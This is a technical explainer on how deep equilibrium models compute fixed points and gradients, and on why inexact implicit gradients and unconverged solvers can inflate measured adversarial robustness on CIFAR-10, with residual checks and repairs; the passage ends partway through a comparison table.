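# Inexact gradients and intermediate-state attacks in the robustness evaluation of deep equilibrium models

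## How deep equilibrium models work and how their robustness is measured

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is a neural network with one layer instead of a stack. To classify an input, it runs a numerical solver until it finds a state that the layer leaves unchanged, then predicts the class from that state. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) introduced the design for language modelling, where it greatly reduced the memory needed for training. Researchers have since used DEQs for image classification, image generation, graph data and several other tasks, which Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) list in *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models*.

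A classifier is adversarially robust if it keeps giving the right answer when someone changes the input slightly to fool it. Researchers measure this by attacking the classifier and counting the inputs it still gets right. Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input. For a DEQ, this gradient comes from a second numerical solve, which may be inaccurate and ignores all the intermediate states of the first solve. An attack can therefore fail because its gradient was poor, which makes the DEQ appear more robust than it is.

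### One layer, applied until nothing changes

Start from a network whose layers all share the same weights and all receive the input. Its states follow

z_n = f(z_{n−1}; x), with z_0 = 0,

where x is the input (an image, say), z_n is the state after n layers and f is the shared layer. Sharing weights costs less than one might think: Bai and colleagues showed that such a network can represent any ordinary network of the same depth if its layers grow linearly wider. Feeding in x at every layer keeps the input relevant. If f did not depend on x and its states settled down, they would typically settle in the same place whatever the picture was.

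Nothing in this recipe fixes the depth. As depth grew, Bai and colleagues observed, each further application of the layer changed the state less, and the states approached a limit that satisfies

z* = f(z*; x).

This limit is the fixed point, or equilibrium. A DEQ solves for it directly instead of applying a stack of layers. For example, if the state is a single number and f(z; x) = az + x, the fixed point is z* = x/(1 − a).

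The obvious way to solve the equation is to apply f repeatedly. If f is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed factor, the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is exactly one fixed point and that iteration converges to it from any start. But trained layers need not be contractions. With a = −1.1, the toy layer has a fixed point at x/2.1, yet each iteration overshoots it by more than the last. Bai and colleagues saw a milder problem in practice, where a deeply stacked self-attention network tended to oscillate around its fixed point after 12 epochs of training instead of converging to it.

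They therefore treated the problem as root-finding. Define the residual g(z; x) = f(z; x) − z, which is zero exactly at a fixed point. Newton's method would correct the state using the inverse of the Jacobian of g (its matrix of partial derivatives), but recomputing that inverse at every step is far too expensive for a large state. Broyden's method uses a running estimate B_n of the inverse instead:

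z_{n+1} = z_n − α B_n g(z_n; x),

where α is a step size. The estimate starts at B_0 = −I, so with α = 1 the opening step is simply one application of the layer. After that, each step adjusts B_n cheaply, from how much the residual changed when the state moved. On the toy layer with a = −1.1, where plain iteration diverges, Broyden's method lands on the fixed point in two steps.

The solver stops when the residual falls below a tolerance or when it reaches its iteration limit. Reaching the limit need not trigger a warning, since the model can still read a prediction from the last state. Loose settings are also tempting, since Bai and colleagues found a limit of 30 iterations sufficient for competitive language modelling and relaxed the tolerance a thousandfold between training and use. DEQs in general have no guarantee that a fixed point exists or that the solver will reach one in the steps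 allowed. Monotone DEQs, a subclass with a restricted layer, do have such a guarantee. The number of iterations needed also varies with the difficulty of the input, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) points out, so a solver that converges on clean images may not converge on attacked ones.

DEQs need less memory to train than ordinary deep networks. Training an ordinary network requires storing the output of every layer for the backward pass, so memory grows with depth. Backpropagating through K solver iterations would likewise take memory proportional to K. A DEQ stores only the final state, the input and the layer itself. On WikiText-103, a language-modelling benchmark, Bai and colleagues measured 24.7 GB for a 70-layer convolutional sequence model and 3.3 GB for its DEQ version, at about the same accuracy. But their DEQs took 2.4 to 2.8 times as long to train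 as the corresponding deep networks, and 1.6 to 1.8 times as long to run.

### The implicit gradient

The saving depends on differentiating z* without going back through the solver. Write J for the Jacobian ∂f/∂z at z*. The state z* changes when x changes, so differentiating both sides of z* = f(z*; x) gives

dz*/dx = J (dz*/dx) + ∂f/∂x,

and collecting terms gives

dz*/dx = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x.

For a loss L computed from z*, the chain rule then yields the implicit gradient:

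dL/dx = (∂L/∂z*) (I − J)⁻¹ (∂f/∂x).

Training uses the same formula with the weights in place of x. The formula relies on the implicit function theorem, which requires f to be continuously differentiable near the fixed point, I − J to be invertible, and z* to actually be a fixed point.

Nobody inverts I − J directly. In real models J can exceed a million rows by a million columns, according to Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*. The way round this is to give the product (∂L/∂z*)(I − J)⁻¹ a name, u, and to notice that u satisfies

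u = uJ + ∂L/∂z*.

This is another fixed-point equation, but it is linear. A backward solver, usually Broyden's method again, finds u by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J, which automatic differentiation can do without computing J explicitly. Multiplying u by ∂f/∂x completes the gradient. Geng and colleagues report that each backward pass takes over 30 Broyden iterations. To avoid these iterations, they proposed phantom gradients, which either differentiate a few applications of the layer or truncate a matrix series. The Jacobian-free gradient needs even less computation because it replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with the identity.

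The equation for u uses only the final state, not the intermediate states z_1, z_2 and so on. This is what makes it appealing for training, but it is a problem for an attacker, especially if the forward solver stopped before converging. The formula then describes a fixed point that the model never reached instead of the model's actual output. For the toy layer with a = 0.9, the implicit formula gives a derivative of 10, but plain iteration stopped after eight steps outputs about 5.7x, so the derivative of the real output is about 5.7. Because the state here is a single number, only the scale of the gradient is wrong. In a state with thousands of components, different directions are off by different factors, so the gradient as a whole can point the wrong way. The implicit gradient, which papers on DEQs call "exact", is exact only if both solvers converge.

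### Attacks and adversarial training

A fixed point that attracts nearby states should absorb small disturbances to the state, but this does not make a DEQ robust to attacks on its input x, because changing x moves the fixed point itself. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) trained a DEQ in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The model classified 92.53% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero under a standard gradient attack.

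*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that is close to the original by some measure of distance and that the classifier gets wrong. For CIFAR-10, the distance limit is commonly an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. The attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is eight levels on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary 8-bit image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker has 3,072 numbers to adjust.

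Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the change that raises the loss most. With y for the correct label, one step is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)) ).

The step moves each colour value up or down by α according to the sign of its gradient entry, and Π clips the result back into the ball. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, which at a step size of 2/255 is enough to move a colour value from one edge of the ball to the other. Because the update uses only signs, an error in the gradient's overall scale does no harm, but an error in its direction can make the attack fail. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version.

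Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop: run PGD on each batch of images, then update the weights on the perturbed images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem,

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights and δ for any perturbation in the ball. They also had an argument for trusting PGD as the inner attack. From 100,000 random starting points around a single image, PGD ended at very similar loss values, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would find much better ones. The evidence came from ordinary networks, where backpropagation supplies the gradient of the network as it actually ran. In a DEQ that assumption may fail, and it may fail in training as well as in testing, because the PGD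 inside the training loop uses an approximate gradient too.

PGD has weaknesses even with a correct gradient. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attributed inflated robustness results to two of them: the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient rounds to zero when the classifier is confident enough. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with preset parameters and counts an image as robust only if it survives all four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size: one keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which is unaffected by rescaling the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth is the Square attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

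Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One model kept 89.48% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% with the ratio loss, so changing the loss function was enough to expose it. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for robust image classifiers, relies on AutoAttack, but it restricts the kinds of model it accepts and invites custom attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the ultimate attack. DEQs require further care because three of the four attacks need a gradient and are only as good as the one the tester supplies.

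The Square attack does not use gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a random search guided by the model's class scores. The l-infinity version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, at the maximum allowed perturbation. It then picks a random square patch, sets each colour channel in the patch to the maximum perturbation up or down, and keeps the change if it shrinks the margin between the true class's score and the highest other score. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, and the search stops at the first misclassification. On a DEQ, each query runs the forward solver used for ordinary predictions and no backward solve, so an inaccurate gradient cannot weaken the attack.

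Random search, which Square uses, is normally weaker than a gradient-based attack in 3,072 dimensions. In Croce and Hein's tests, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 53.10% accuracy under Square alone and 44.04% under the full AutoAttack. When Square lowers accuracy more than PGD does, it is reasonable to suspect a problem with PGD's gradient.

### Why a high score proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Each successful attack produces a real adversarial example, which anyone can confirm by running the model on it. A failure means only that this attack, with this gradient and this budget, did not find one. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the same images, provided the solver settings stay the same. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to show that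 no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that works.

The upper bound that an attack gives on robust accuracy can be tight. Croce and Hein tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had been mathematically proven to have at least 93.32% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 points. The lower bound in this case comes from the proof, since an attack alone provides only the upper bound.

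The bound can be very loose under gradient obfuscation, where a model appears robust because the attacker's gradient is too uninformative to find the adversarial inputs that exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient obfuscation. They broke six completely and one partially. They distinguish shattered gradients (missing or incorrect, sometimes through numerical instability), stochastic gradients (from randomness in the model) and vanishing or exploding gradients, which often arise when a defence repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as input.

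A DEQ with an unconverged solver seems to have shattered gradients, since its implicit gradient is incorrect. A DEQ also takes its own output as input, so differentiating through many solver iterations could instead make the gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues note that some defences break gradient descent unintentionally.

They also listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
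- Black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs, do better than white-box attacks, which have full access to the model.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail to reach 100% success, although an unlimited attacker could turn any image into any other.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

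Any of these signs is good evidence that the attack is not working properly, but the absence of all five is much weaker evidence that it is working. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They tested a defence that adds learned amounts of random noise inside the network and found that it shows none of the five signs. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, with perturbations up to 4/255, one version of the noise raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 noise samples, accuracy fell to 44.50%, which is lower than for the network without noise.

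*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states that the items in its longer checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. The alternative is an adaptive attack, designed around a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) develops such attacks against thirteen published defences. It examines each defence's paper and code for likely weak points, then in most cases builds a loss function that gradient descent can optimise effectively. In a DEQ, the solver is the likely weak point.

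### The test bed

Yang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2022) built adaptive attacks of this kind for DEQs without a convergence guarantee. They used CIFAR-10 and two model sizes that allow comparison with standard stacked-layer image classifiers. DEQ-Large has 10 million parameters, about as many as ResNet-18, and DEQ-XL has 48 million, about as many as WideResNet-34-10. They used Broyden's method as the solver for both the forward and backward passes, and PGD-10 with a step size of 2/255 inside the 8/255 ball for adversarial training.

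An implicit-trained DEQ, which the paper calls "exact-trained", used the implicit gradient during training both to craft the adversarial images and to update the weights. An unrolling-trained DEQ instead used a phantom gradient for both, computed by differentiating through five damped applications of the layer. A solver budget of 8/7 means at most 8 forward and 7 backward iterations. Yang and colleagues also trained implicit versions at 18/20, 30/30 and 50/50. On clean images, the 8/7 unrolling-trained DEQ-Large has an accuracy of 78.03% and the 50/50 implicit-trained one 73.51%, both well below the 92.53% of the model without adversarial training. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy in ordinary networks too.

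Yang and colleagues used two kinds of attack. Ready-made attacks are standard ones, such as PGD or AutoAttack, that use only a gradient taken at the final state. Intermediate-state attacks estimate the gradient at one or more of the states before the final one. Yang and colleagues also tried defences that predict from an early state or from the average of all states.

From each training run, they kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ready-made PGD-10, which used the same gradient as training. If obfuscation inflates that accuracy, this rule will tend to select an obfuscated checkpoint. They left white-box tests of the other checkpoints to future work, so it is unclear how much this matters.

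The evidence is also limited to a single dataset. Yang and colleagues did not test adversarially trained DEQs on ImageNet because they lacked time. They report no error bars, so a difference of a point or two between attacks or models could easily be noise, though gaps of twenty or forty points are less likely to be.

The robust accuracy measured for a DEQ therefore depends on the model, how close the forward solver came to equilibrium, which gradient the attack used, and which of the solver's states that gradient took into account.

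## First check: did the forward solver reach a fixed point?

The implicit gradient is valid only at a fixed point, so a tester should find out whether the forward solver reached one before trusting any attack that relies on this gradient. The check takes one number per state. Apply the layer once more to the state z_n and measure how far it moves, relative to the size of the result:

r_n = ‖f(z_n; x) − z_n‖ / ‖f(z_n; x)‖,

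where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector. This is the relative residual. Broyden's method already computes f(z_n; x) − z_n as it goes, so recording r_n costs almost nothing.

### How to read the relative residual

The relative residual is zero at a fixed point. At the all-zero starting state it is exactly 1 for any layer, because f(0; x) − 0 is just f(0; x). A value still near 1 after several iterations therefore means the solver has made no progress by this measure. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) uses 0.001 as its convergence threshold. Another common rule, described in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025), stops the solver when the plain difference between successive states falls below a tolerance. That difference depends on the scale of the states, so a tolerance that is strict for one model can be loose for another.

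A fairly small residual does not always mean that the iterate is near the fixed point. The toy layer f(z; x) = az + x with a = 0.9 has a relative residual of only 0.07 after eight plain iterations, but the iterate has covered little more than half the distance to the fixed point. For this layer, the remaining distance equals the unscaled residual divided by 1 − a, so the same residual corresponds to a larger distance as a approaches 1.

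The tester should compute the residual for each image separately. An average over the test set can hide a minority of images on which the solver fails, and attacks on those images may fail because their gradients are inaccurate.

The check is needed on attacked images as much as on clean ones. PGD computes a new gradient after every step, so at most one of the ten gradients in PGD-10 is computed at the clean image. Yang and colleagues say it is an open question whether the solvers of general DEQs still converge on perturbed inputs. They do not state whether the residuals they plot come from clean or attacked images.

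### An illustration: a gradient with the wrong sign

The toy layer also shows how badly the implicit gradient can fail. This is an illustration, not a trained model. Set a = 1.5 and apply the layer n times, starting from zero. The state is then

z_n = (1 + a + a² + … + a^(n−1)) x = x (aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1).

After eight steps the output is about 49.3x, so its derivative with respect to x is about 49.3. The fixed point is x/(1 − 1.5) = −2x, so the implicit formula gives a derivative of −2. This is the exact derivative of the fixed point, but the iteration never reached that point.

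Suppose the loss rises with the output. The attacker should then increase x, but the implicit gradient is negative, so PGD decreases x at every step until x reaches the edge of the allowed range. With a limit of 8/255, the output ends up about 1.5 lower than on the clean input, so the loss is lower too. Extra steps do not help because the gradient has the wrong sign at every step.

On the same layer, Broyden's method reaches −2x in two steps, so the implicit derivative, −2, is correct. With the same weights, the network computes a different function with each solver, and the implicit formula gives the correct derivative for only one of them.

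The relative residual of the failed run is 0.34 after eight steps. With more steps it settles at one third, because the state and the absolute residual grow at the same rate. A value of 0.34 therefore does not mean that the solver is two thirds of the way to a fixed point. If the relative residual levels off well above zero, the solver has failed to converge, even if the value is far below 1.

A real state has many components, and if the layer is linear, the same arithmetic applies along each eigenvector of its Jacobian J. Under plain iteration, the implicit formula gives the gradient the wrong sign along eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 1, exaggerates it along those with eigenvalues slightly below 1, and is about right along those with eigenvalues near zero. The attacker cannot tell from the gradient alone which components are accurate.

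### A trained model that fails the check

Yang and colleagues found a failure of this kind in the implicit-trained DEQ-Large with a budget of 8/7. The relative residual was above 0.75 at every state according to their main text, and above 1.0 according to a caption in their appendix. With either figure, eight iterations of Broyden's method left the model about as far from a fixed point, by this measure, as its all-zero starting state.

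Its clean accuracy gave no hint of this. At 78.24%, it was slightly higher than the 78.03% of the unrolling-trained model, whose solver does settle. The cross-check came from attacking the model in several ways:

| Attack on the 8/7 implicit-trained DEQ-Large | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24 |
| PGD-10, implicit gradient | 79.97 |
| PGD with 1,000 steps, implicit gradient | 80.10 |
| PGD-10, unrolled phantom gradient | 37.07 |
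| PGD with 1,000 steps, unrolled phantom gradient | 36.39 |
| Square | 5.95 |

With the implicit gradient, the attack made the model more accurate than it was on clean images. The gradient may have pointed the wrong way and lowered the loss, as in the toy example, or the model may have learned to recognise the attack's perturbations because it was trained on the same attack. Either way, a tester should check the gradient when robust accuracy is higher than clean accuracy. Using a hundred times more steps did not reveal the problem.

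The result with the unrolled gradient is more worrying because it looks normal. The 50/50 implicit-trained model scores 36.70% under the same attack, so a tester who switched gradients and got 37.07% would probably accept it. The Square attack then showed that the true robust accuracy is at most 5.95%. The unrolled gradient removed more than half of the error but still overstated robustness by about 31 percentage points.

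One likely explanation is that the unrolled gradient is also taken through a computation that this model does not perform. It differentiates through a few extra applications of the layer and ignores the eight Broyden steps that produced the final state. This mismatch matters less when the solver has converged, because the extra applications then barely change the state, but here they may change it substantially.

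The attack used during training relied on the same gradient, so the model was trained on images that were not really adversarial. This would explain why it has so little robustness to attacks that get around the obfuscation.

*Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021) describes how a DEQ's fixed points become harder to find as the model improves during training, though the work did not involve attacks. By the end of training, a solver can need more than three times as many iterations to reach the same tolerance. If the number of iterations is fixed, the residual grows instead. Bai and colleagues warned that such a limit cannot guarantee a state close to the fixed point, and that the backward pass may then produce very noisy gradients. A tester should therefore measure the residual on the checkpoint under attack, since the solver may have converged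 on an earlier checkpoint from the same run but not on this one.

### Repair by more solver iterations

The obvious repair is a larger solver budget. Yang and colleagues trained a separate DEQ-Large for each budget and attacked the final state with PGD-10, using both gradients:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10, implicit gradient (%) | PGD-10, unrolled gradient (%) | Training speed (samples per second) |
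|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, 8/7 | 78.24 | 79.97 | 37.07 | 28.3 |
| Implicit, 18/20 | 73.16 | 39.92 | 40.00 | 22.3 |
| Implicit, 30/30 | 81.17 | 41.51 | 37.12 | 7.6 |
| Implicit, 50/50 | 73.51 | 37.29 | 36.70 | 5.3 |
| Unrolled, 8/7 | 78.03 | 48.03 | 42.67 | 35.4 |

Going from 8/7 to 18/20 restored convergence and eliminated the false 80%, but reduced training speed by about a fifth. The two gradients now give almost the same accuracy, as expected if both approximate the same quantity at a real fixed point. Square is also weaker than PGD on this model, as is usual.

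Larger budgets brought no clear benefit. The 50/50 model trained at less than a quarter of the speed of the 18/20 one and had slightly lower robust accuracy. Clean accuracy went from 73% to 81% and back as the budget grew, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the solver. Yang and colleagues plot residuals for the 8/7 and 18/20 budgets but not for the two larger ones, so the evidence that the larger two converge is less direct.

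These models all had the larger budget during training. Giving an already trained model more iterations at test time is different because it changes the classifier. When Bai and colleagues stopped a DEQ after 6 iterations instead of 17 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 89.1%. Anyone who later changes the iteration limit or the tolerance therefore has to measure the robustness again.

### Repair by stronger regularisation

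Another approach is to make the fixed point easier to reach. How easily a solver reaches it depends largely on the spectral radius of J, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. For the toy layer, the spectral radius is |a|. If it is below 1 at the fixed point, plain iteration converges from any nearby state, and plain iteration on the backward equation also converges.

Computing the spectral radius of a large model at every training step is too expensive. Bai and colleagues instead penalise the Frobenius norm of J, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral radius. They estimate it from one random vector ε per input and add the term

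γ ‖εᵀJ‖² / d

to the training loss, where d is the size of the state and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, this cut the number of iterations from 17 to 6 and reduced accuracy only from 93.6% to 93.1%. Bai and colleagues were careful to add that the penalty alleviates the growing instability without fundamentally solving it.

In adversarial training it did not help enough. Yang and colleagues had used γ = 0.4 for the failed model, and they raised it in steps up to 3.2 while keeping the 8/7 budget and the implicit gradient:

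| Weight γ | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10, implicit gradient (%) | Square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 78.24 | 79.97 | 5.95 |
| 0.8 | 82.27 | 71.00 | 10.00 |
| 1.2 | 80.64 | 48.71 | 32.54 |
| 1.6 | 78.82 | 62.23 | 23.85 |
| 2.0 | 67.34 | 61.77 | 4.21 |
| 3.2 | 66.70 | 65.22 | 2.72 |

At every weight, all the relative residuals stayed above 0.6. Square reduced accuracy more than PGD each time, by 16 points at γ = 1.2 and by more than 60 at γ = 3.2. The model with γ = 1.2 is the most likely to mislead a tester, because its 48.71% accuracy under PGD is almost the same as the unrolling-trained model's 48.03%. The tester could have found the problem by checking the residual, without running any attack.

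Yang and colleagues also tracked the average spectral radius during two training runs. In the unrolling-trained run, with γ = 0.4, it stayed below or around 1 throughout. The implicit-trained run became unstable even though its penalty was eight times as strong (γ = 3.2). Its average spectral radius rose far above 1 from about the 65th checkpoint, while accuracy under PGD-10 exceeded 60%.

The timing of the Jacobian penalty may explain this. Yang and colleagues list training settings that switch the penalty off at epoch 90 of 150. If the roughly 100 checkpoints in the trace are evenly spaced, the 65th falls shortly after that switch, and the penalty may have worked for as long as it was on. They report no run that kept it on until the end, so their sweep does not rule out that a permanent penalty would restore convergence.

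The spectral radius can help explain why the solver failed, but the residual is still needed to test whether it did. Broyden's method may converge when the spectral radius is above 1, and may need more than eight iterations even when it is below 1.

### Repair by unrolled training

In the most effective repair, Yang and colleagues kept the 8/7 budget and γ = 0.4 but trained with the unrolled phantom gradient. The relative residual at the final state fell to 0.04. This model trained the fastest of those in the budget comparison and had the highest accuracy under PGD-10 with the unrolled gradient. Yang and colleagues link the better convergence to an earlier finding by Geng and colleagues that training with this gradient has a side effect similar to Jacobian regularisation.

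Part of the improvement from 0.75 to 0.04 may come from extra applications of the layer. This model's final state comes after both the eight solver iterations and the unrolled applications of the layer, whereas the implicit-trained model applies its layer only once more after the solver stops. The 0.04 is also still forty times the threshold that Sato and Iiduka use, so the implicit gradient could still be somewhat wrong. An approximate inverse adds its own error even at a converged state.

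### Layers that guarantee a fixed point

Designers can also restrict the layer so that a fixed point must exist. The monotone DEQ of Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, uses the layer σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is a standard activation function such as ReLU. There is exactly one fixed point for every input if, for some m > 0,

vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖² for every vector v.

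Ordinary training tends to push W out of this region. Winston and Kolter therefore write it as

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ,

which satisfies the condition for any matrices A and B, and let training adjust A and B freely.

For the toy layer, the condition requires a to be at most 1 − m. This rules out a = 1.5 but allows a = −3, where plain iteration diverges. A damped iteration that keeps three quarters of the old state and adds one quarter of the layer's output reaches the fixed point x/4 in one step when a = −3. Winston and Kolter use solvers of this general kind, including a damped iteration that converges if its step size is small enough and Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for any positive step size.

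The guarantee applies to the layer and the solver together. Winston and Kolter also trained DEQs with the same monotone form of W but used Broyden's method to find the fixed point. These models diverged within the first few epochs, even with 300 iterations allowed. A tester evaluating a monotone DEQ should therefore check that the code uses a solver the theorem covers. The weights also matter because the speed of convergence depends on the margin m, and rounding the weights to save memory changes W. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies that case.

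Monotone DEQs have stayed fairly small. The best one that Winston and Kolter trained on CIFAR-10 had about a million parameters and reached 89.0% clean accuracy.

Sato and Iiduka start from a larger model, the multiscale DEQ, which processes an image at several resolutions at once. To make the layer a contraction, they bound how much each part of it can stretch distances between states and combine the bounds into a single factor L for the whole layer, which has to be below 1. Their most important change is to the normalisation step. This step usually divides by the standard deviation of the features, which can stretch distances enormously when that deviation is close to zero, so their version only subtracts the mean.

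The bound is useful to a tester because it holds for every input, including those an attacker chooses. It also covers the backward solve, because the backward iteration stretches distances by at most a factor of L too.

On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 18 iterations at test time, Sato and Iiduka measured the following:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Average iterations at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiscale DEQ | 93.23 | 18.0 |
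| Lipschitz version, L = 14.43 | 93.73 | 15.5 |
| Lipschitz version, L = 1.0 | 91.44 | 4.8 |
| Lipschitz version, L = 0.03 | 90.47 | 2.0 |

The ordinary model, which had no adversarial training, used essentially its full budget on clean images, so its solver rarely, if ever, got below the 0.001 threshold before reaching the limit. Solvers can therefore fail to converge in models other than those Yang and colleagues trained. Of the three Lipschitz versions, only the one with L = 0.03 clearly has the guarantee, and it loses almost three points of accuracy.

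A solver that is guaranteed to converge eventually may still not converge within its iteration budget. On ImageNet, a Lipschitz model with L = 0.794 averaged 13.3 iterations out of a maximum of 14. This is unsurprising, because 14 plain iterations with that L are guaranteed to shrink the residual only to about 4% of its initial size, and a thousandfold reduction could take 30. Sato and Iiduka use a faster solver, Anderson acceleration, but the contraction theorem they rely on applies to plain iteration. The tester therefore still has to measure the residual.

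Designers have a reason to avoid a very small L, because a layer that converges too easily can express less. *Mutual Equilibrium* (2026), which applies fixed-point iteration to several types of data, penalises the residual directly but keeps the spectral radius between a lower and an upper limit. Models trained this way may converge slowly by design.

*Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* uses a reversible solver, so ordinary backpropagation can go through the steps that produced the output. The gradient therefore does not depend on whether those steps reached a fixed point.

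None of this makes a classifier robust. Sato and Iiduka report no adversarial attack on their models and mention robustness only in their review of related work. Their bound limits how strongly the layer responds to its state z, but not to the image x. With f(z; x) = 0.03z + 50x, for example, the solver converges almost at once, but any change in x still changes the output by more than 50 times as much.

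## Approximate gradients and how far they point from the true one

Even at a true fixed point, every practical method has to approximate the inverse in the implicit gradient. With gradients written as column vectors, all of these methods compute

∇ₓL ≈ (∂f/∂x)ᵀ D (∂L/∂z),

where J = ∂f/∂z, as before, and D stands in for (I − Jᵀ)⁻¹. Automatic differentiation supplies the other two factors almost exactly, so at a fixed point any real error in the gradient comes from D.

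### Five substitutes for the inverse

The most direct choice is to run the ordinary backward solver and stop it after K iterations. This is usually accurate if K is large enough, but not always. Geng and colleagues tried it on one-layer networks with contraction factors from 0.9 to 0.9999. In the badly conditioned cases, with factors close to 1, Broyden's method diverged on the backward equation. Further iterations did not reliably turn the result towards the true gradient, and its length tended to explode. A tester can catch this by recording the backward relative residual,

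‖u − Jᵀu − ∂L/∂z‖ / ‖∂L/∂z‖,

where u is the vector that the backward solver returned. It costs one extra multiplication by Jᵀ.

Another choice starts from the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series:

(I − Jᵀ)⁻¹ = I + Jᵀ + (Jᵀ)² + (Jᵀ)³ + …

The Neumann phantom gradient keeps the first k terms. Geng and colleagues also add a damping factor λ between 0 and 1. They replace Jᵀ by the mixture C = λJᵀ + (1 − λ)I and use

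D = λ(I + C + C² + … + Cᵏ⁻¹).

The damped and plain infinite series have the same sum whenever both converge. Mixing in the identity makes the truncated sum better conditioned but slows convergence.

The unrolled phantom gradient gets to nearly the same place by a different route. It takes the solver's final state as a constant, applies the damped layer k more times,

z ← λf(z; x) + (1 − λ)z,

and backpropagates through those k steps. At an exact fixed point the state does not move, so J is the same at every step and the unrolled and Neumann gradients coincide. Away from a fixed point they differ. The unrolled gradient is then still the exact gradient of a real computation, namely those k steps, whereas a Neumann gradient with k above 1 is in general not the gradient of anything the model could run. Geng and colleagues found the unrolled form less sensitive to the choice of k.

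The Jacobian-free gradient sets D = I. Wu Fung, Heaton and colleagues (2021) developed it in *JFB* to train without solving any linear system. It is the k = 1 case of the undamped Neumann series, although Wu Fung and colleagues count it as order zero.

The Jacobian-free gradient is also easy to use by accident. Their sample code runs the forward solver with gradient tracking off, then applies the layer once more with tracking on. An attack library that computes the gradient of such a model gets the Jacobian-free gradient, with no warning. The pseudocode of Geng and colleagues creates a different problem. It adds the unrolled steps only in training mode, so in inference mode no gradient flows from the loss through the equilibrium layer to the image. A tester should read the model's backward pass before attacking through it.

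The last substitute reuses work from the forward solve. Broyden's method maintains an estimate Bₙ of the inverse of J − I, so −Bₙᵀ is an estimate of (I − Jᵀ)⁻¹. *SHINE* (Ramzi, Mannel and colleagues, 2021) uses −Bₙᵀ directly as D.

SHINE's weakness is that Bₙ, which the forward solver builds to find the fixed point, contains information about J only in the directions the solver moved. Bₙ starts at −I, and each iteration changes it by a rank-one matrix. The CIFAR-10 model that Ramzi and colleagues used has a state of about 50,000 dimensions, so after 20 iterations D still acts as the identity on all but a few dozen of them at most. SHINE's gradient is therefore mostly the Jacobian-free gradient with corrections. Ramzi and colleagues prove that it converges to the true gradient, but for ordinary Broyden's method the proof assumes that the search directions keep spanning the whole state space,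 which they call debatable in practice.

The SHINE estimate is occasionally very bad. Ramzi and colleagues noticed that its norm was unusually large in these cases, so on ImageNet they used the Jacobian-free gradient instead whenever the SHINE vector was more than 1.3 times as long. This happened for 2 of 32,000 images. They also tried starting the ordinary backward solver from the SHINE estimate and running it for a few iterations.

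| Method | D | Backward cost | Memory | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated backward solve | Result of K solver iterations | About K products with Jᵀ | Independent of forward depth | Diverges when I − J is badly conditioned |
| Neumann phantom | λ(I + C + … + Cᵏ⁻¹) | k products | Constant | Later terms explode if C stretches vectors |
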